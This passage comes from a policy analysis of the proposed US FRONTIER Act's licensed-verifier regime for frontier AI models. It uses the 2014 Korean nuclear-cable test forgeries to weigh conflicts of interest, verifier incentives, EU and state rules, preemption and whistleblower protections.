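Under the proposed rules, skipping a test would be riskier than it was for the Korean certifiers in 2014. The verifier would have described its methods in a plan beforehand, and its report would have to list the methods it used and any limits on its work. A senior person would also have to certify that the report left out nothing important. If the verifier dropped a test, its report would visibly differ from its plan. To hide this, it would have to claim that it had done the test, as the Korean certifiers allegedly did when they fabricated results. Only the raw records or a repeat of the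 test would expose the false claim.

### A tester with the wrong owners

For the compliance audit, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other". That would stop OpenAI from owning a share of its auditor, but it may not stop OpenAI's employees from doing so, because the ban applies to the two organisations. The investors in Saehan TEP, the tester, were individuals, and their ties were to KEPCO E&C, which reviewed the tests, rather than to the tester's client, JS Cable. A ban on financial interests between tester and client would not have covered them.

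The compliance auditor must also disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, but this requirement would not cover a passive investor who did not work on it.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules for licensed verifiers on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure. Verifiers would also have to audit their own staff and leadership for independence. These rules could cover investors and their families, as Korea's 2014 investment ban covers spouses, parents and children. Federal ethics law already bars officials from working on matters in which they, their spouse or their minor children have a financial interest. If a Commerce Department reviewer had ties like those at KEPCO E&C, that law would cover many but not all of them.

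### Who could fire the verifier

The developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. The bill bars developers from making a compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, but its section on licensed verifiers has no such ban and doesn't limit how often a developer may change verifiers.

Supporters emphasize the government's power to revoke a licence. Fathom praised the bill for licensing competing verifiers and for letting the government act when a verifier's work fails in practice. Whether the threat of revocation would deter a verifier depends on how many clients it has.

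Suppose a verifier has n clients who each pay the same amount. If it reports a serious problem honestly, there is a chance q that the developer will leave. If it softens the report, it keeps the client, but there is a chance p that someone will find out and it will lose its licence and all n clients. Softening the report pays if

p × n < q, or p < q / n

| Clients | Softening pays if developers always leave after a bad report and detection is below | Softening pays if one in five leaves and detection is below |
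|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |

Perhaps only six companies would count as very large, so several competing verifiers would have one or two clients each, and the threat of revocation would deter them least. The calculation ignores conscience and the risk of prison, so it probably makes verifiers look less honest than they would be. But it suggests a remedy that the July text lacks. If a developer had to keep its verifier for a fixed term, or needed the Under Secretary's permission to dismiss it, q would fall, and a modest chance of detection would be enough.

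A shortage of verifiers could also make it harder to revoke a licence. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first licence going to one with room for clients, even if no other verifier had a licence by then. The bill obliges the Under Secretary to revoke a licence after certain findings, such as a loss of independence or obsolete methods. But the Under Secretary would surely hesitate to make such a finding if revocation left every developer without a verifier. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number of verifiers, their independence and whether they could meet demand. That would make a shortage hard to ignore, but the office could only recommend a solution.

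It is also odd to require a firm to be independent of the AI industry when it would earn most of its income from AI developers. The regulations would have to explain how a firm could be independent while earning its income that way.

### What Europe and the American states require

The rules already in place require much less outside assessment than the bill would. They differ mostly in how easily a developer can skip outside assessment.

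| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Developers of the riskiest models must evaluate them but need not hire an outsider; the European Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Signatories use independent evaluators for serious risks, with two exceptions |
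| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required; large developers must disclose how they use outside assessors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None required; similar disclosures |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | A third party, hired by the developer, audits compliance each year |

The first exception in the EU code covers a model at least as safe as one already assessed. The second covers a developer that looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

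This second exception could become a loophole, since a developer might offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. But it also removes one of the motives behind the Korean forgeries, where suppliers faced long waits for certifiers and deadlines they couldn't move. A European developer in that position can admit that nobody tested the model. That is better than a false certificate, because other people can see that the test is missing and respond.

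The Commission can test a model itself, and a similar power to test the Korean cable would have been enough to expose it, if a regulator had used that power. The code's ordinary reporting would have helped less, because an outside evaluator's findings generally reach the Commission through the developer.

California's law would penalise a developer that misrepresented an outside evaluator's result in its own safety reports, but not one that truthfully disclosed that it had used no evaluator. A proposed successor to New York's RAISE Act would go further by requiring independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

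The FRONTIER Act would block that proposal. It would bar states from imposing their own audit requirements on AI developers for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. The sponsors' June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed a broader ban that would have expired after three years. The narrower July ban has no expiry date.

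A single national system would avoid wasting scarce auditors on several versions of the same audit. But a mistake by the one licensing office would affect the whole country, and no state could require a second opinion. Korea had one regulator for all its reactors, and when it missed the forgeries, nobody else was in a position to find them.

### Private verifiers, developers' auditors or government testers

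Supporters of licensed verifiers want the law to leave room for better tests. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes that the bill doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. This is sensible, because tests for AI models can go out of date within months. But without a fixed pass mark like the cable's, a verifier that chooses its own methods and weighs benefits against risks would rarely need to forge results to pass a model. It would help if verifiers had to state in their plans which results would count as a failure.

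Fathom's hope that poor work will show up in practice is also less convincing for rare disasters. No accident exposed the Korean cable while it was in use. A bad audit of a dangerous AI model could look fine for years, or until the model caused a disaster that revoking a licence could not undo.

OpenAI published its own plan on 2 June 2026. According to a marked-up copy by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the company wanted Congress to turn recent and pending state laws, including Illinois', into federal law and then override the states. Since Illinois has developers hire their own auditors, a national version would presumably do so too. This would be quick to set up because developers could hire existing firms. Developers would also still pay their own auditors, as JS Cable paid Saehan TEP.

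OpenAI also proposed strengthening CAISI, the federal testing centre. The case for government testers is strongest for biological and nuclear weapons, where a realistic test may require secrets that a private firm can't lawfully see. Government testers also don't depend on fees from the companies they test. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. If a moderately deep audit costs a little over $1 million, as Brundage and colleagues estimate, that would be enough for dozens of them a year.

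The Korean case gives little reason to rely on the state alone, though. The state had approved the certifiers that skipped tests in 2014, and the government that regulated KHNP also held a majority of its parent company. The American government doesn't own the leading AI developers, but it buys from them and wants them to stay ahead of China's. A minister could pressure a government tester for reasons unrelated to fees. Government testers would probably be most useful for repeating some of the private verifiers' tests without telling the verifiers in advance which ones.

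The pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would remove the developer's choice of auditor. In the calculation above, q would fall to nearly zero, because a developer couldn't take its money to another auditor. In Korea, a fund would have ended the commercial link between JS Cable and Saehan TEP. But it would not have stopped KHNP from telling KEPCO E&C to make the results acceptable, if that is what happened. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to pay a fee to cover registration costs, so the government could collect money for audits in a similar way.

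Other proposals are voluntary. AEF-1, a standard from a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that developers can't shop around for lenient terms, and observe cooling-off periods. A dishonest tester would ignore these rules, or agree to them and lie. The proposals mainly help honest evaluators, because if they all insist on the same terms, a developer can't replace one with another that asks for less.

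Disclosure might well have mattered in Korea. A list of Saehan TEP's investors that showed their family connections to KEPCO E&C would have given any outsider who read it a reason to ask for the Canadian report.

### Protecting people who report a false audit

Tips exposed the Korean forgeries of 2012 and 2013, and rules about independence don't produce tips. The June draft would have forbidden AI companies to retaliate against employees or independent contractors who reported a violation of federal AI law. Workers who suffered retaliation could have got their jobs back, with double back pay and damages. The July bill dropped this protection.

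Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the new version gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is nearly right, although any member of the public could confidentially report a "critical safety incident", such as stolen model weights or loss of control over a model. The list of such incidents does not include falsified audits, and the Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers but not those from the public.

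Existing laws differ in whom they protect:

| Law | Who is protected | Would it cover an auditor's employee? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 draft | Employees and independent contractors of AI companies | Unclear |
| July 2026 bill | Nobody specifically | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers' employees who work on serious safety risks | No |
| New York's general labour law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors who report lawbreaking or public danger | Yes |
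| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and suppliers' staff who report breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Yes |

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. That channel would have been little use to a Saehan TEP employee, who worked for the testing company. California's general whistleblower law covers employees of any company who report lawbreaking, but falsifying an evaluation that no law requires may not always be illegal. The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules doesn't mention employment protections, so these laws would probably survive it.

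Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups backed a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and warned Congress that such protections "must never be traded for preemption", meaning a federal ban on state AI laws. The July bill would give the industry such a ban without the whistleblower protections.

Even a modest change in people's willingness to speak up could matter. Suppose ten people know about a forged report, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If fear of being fired halves each person's chance, that falls to about 22%. Korea's largest surcharge starts to deter a big forger when the chance that someone reports reaches one in three, so in this example fear of retaliation decides whether the forgery pays. Real colleagues influence one another, and if nobody dares to go first, the chance could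 be much lower than 22%.

Protection can only help people who know something is wrong. The Canadian laboratory's staff knew the cable had failed, but they may never have seen the report that KEPCO E&C accepted. If Korea had published its qualification reports, even with parts blacked out, an employee there might have recognised the test and noticed the result had changed.
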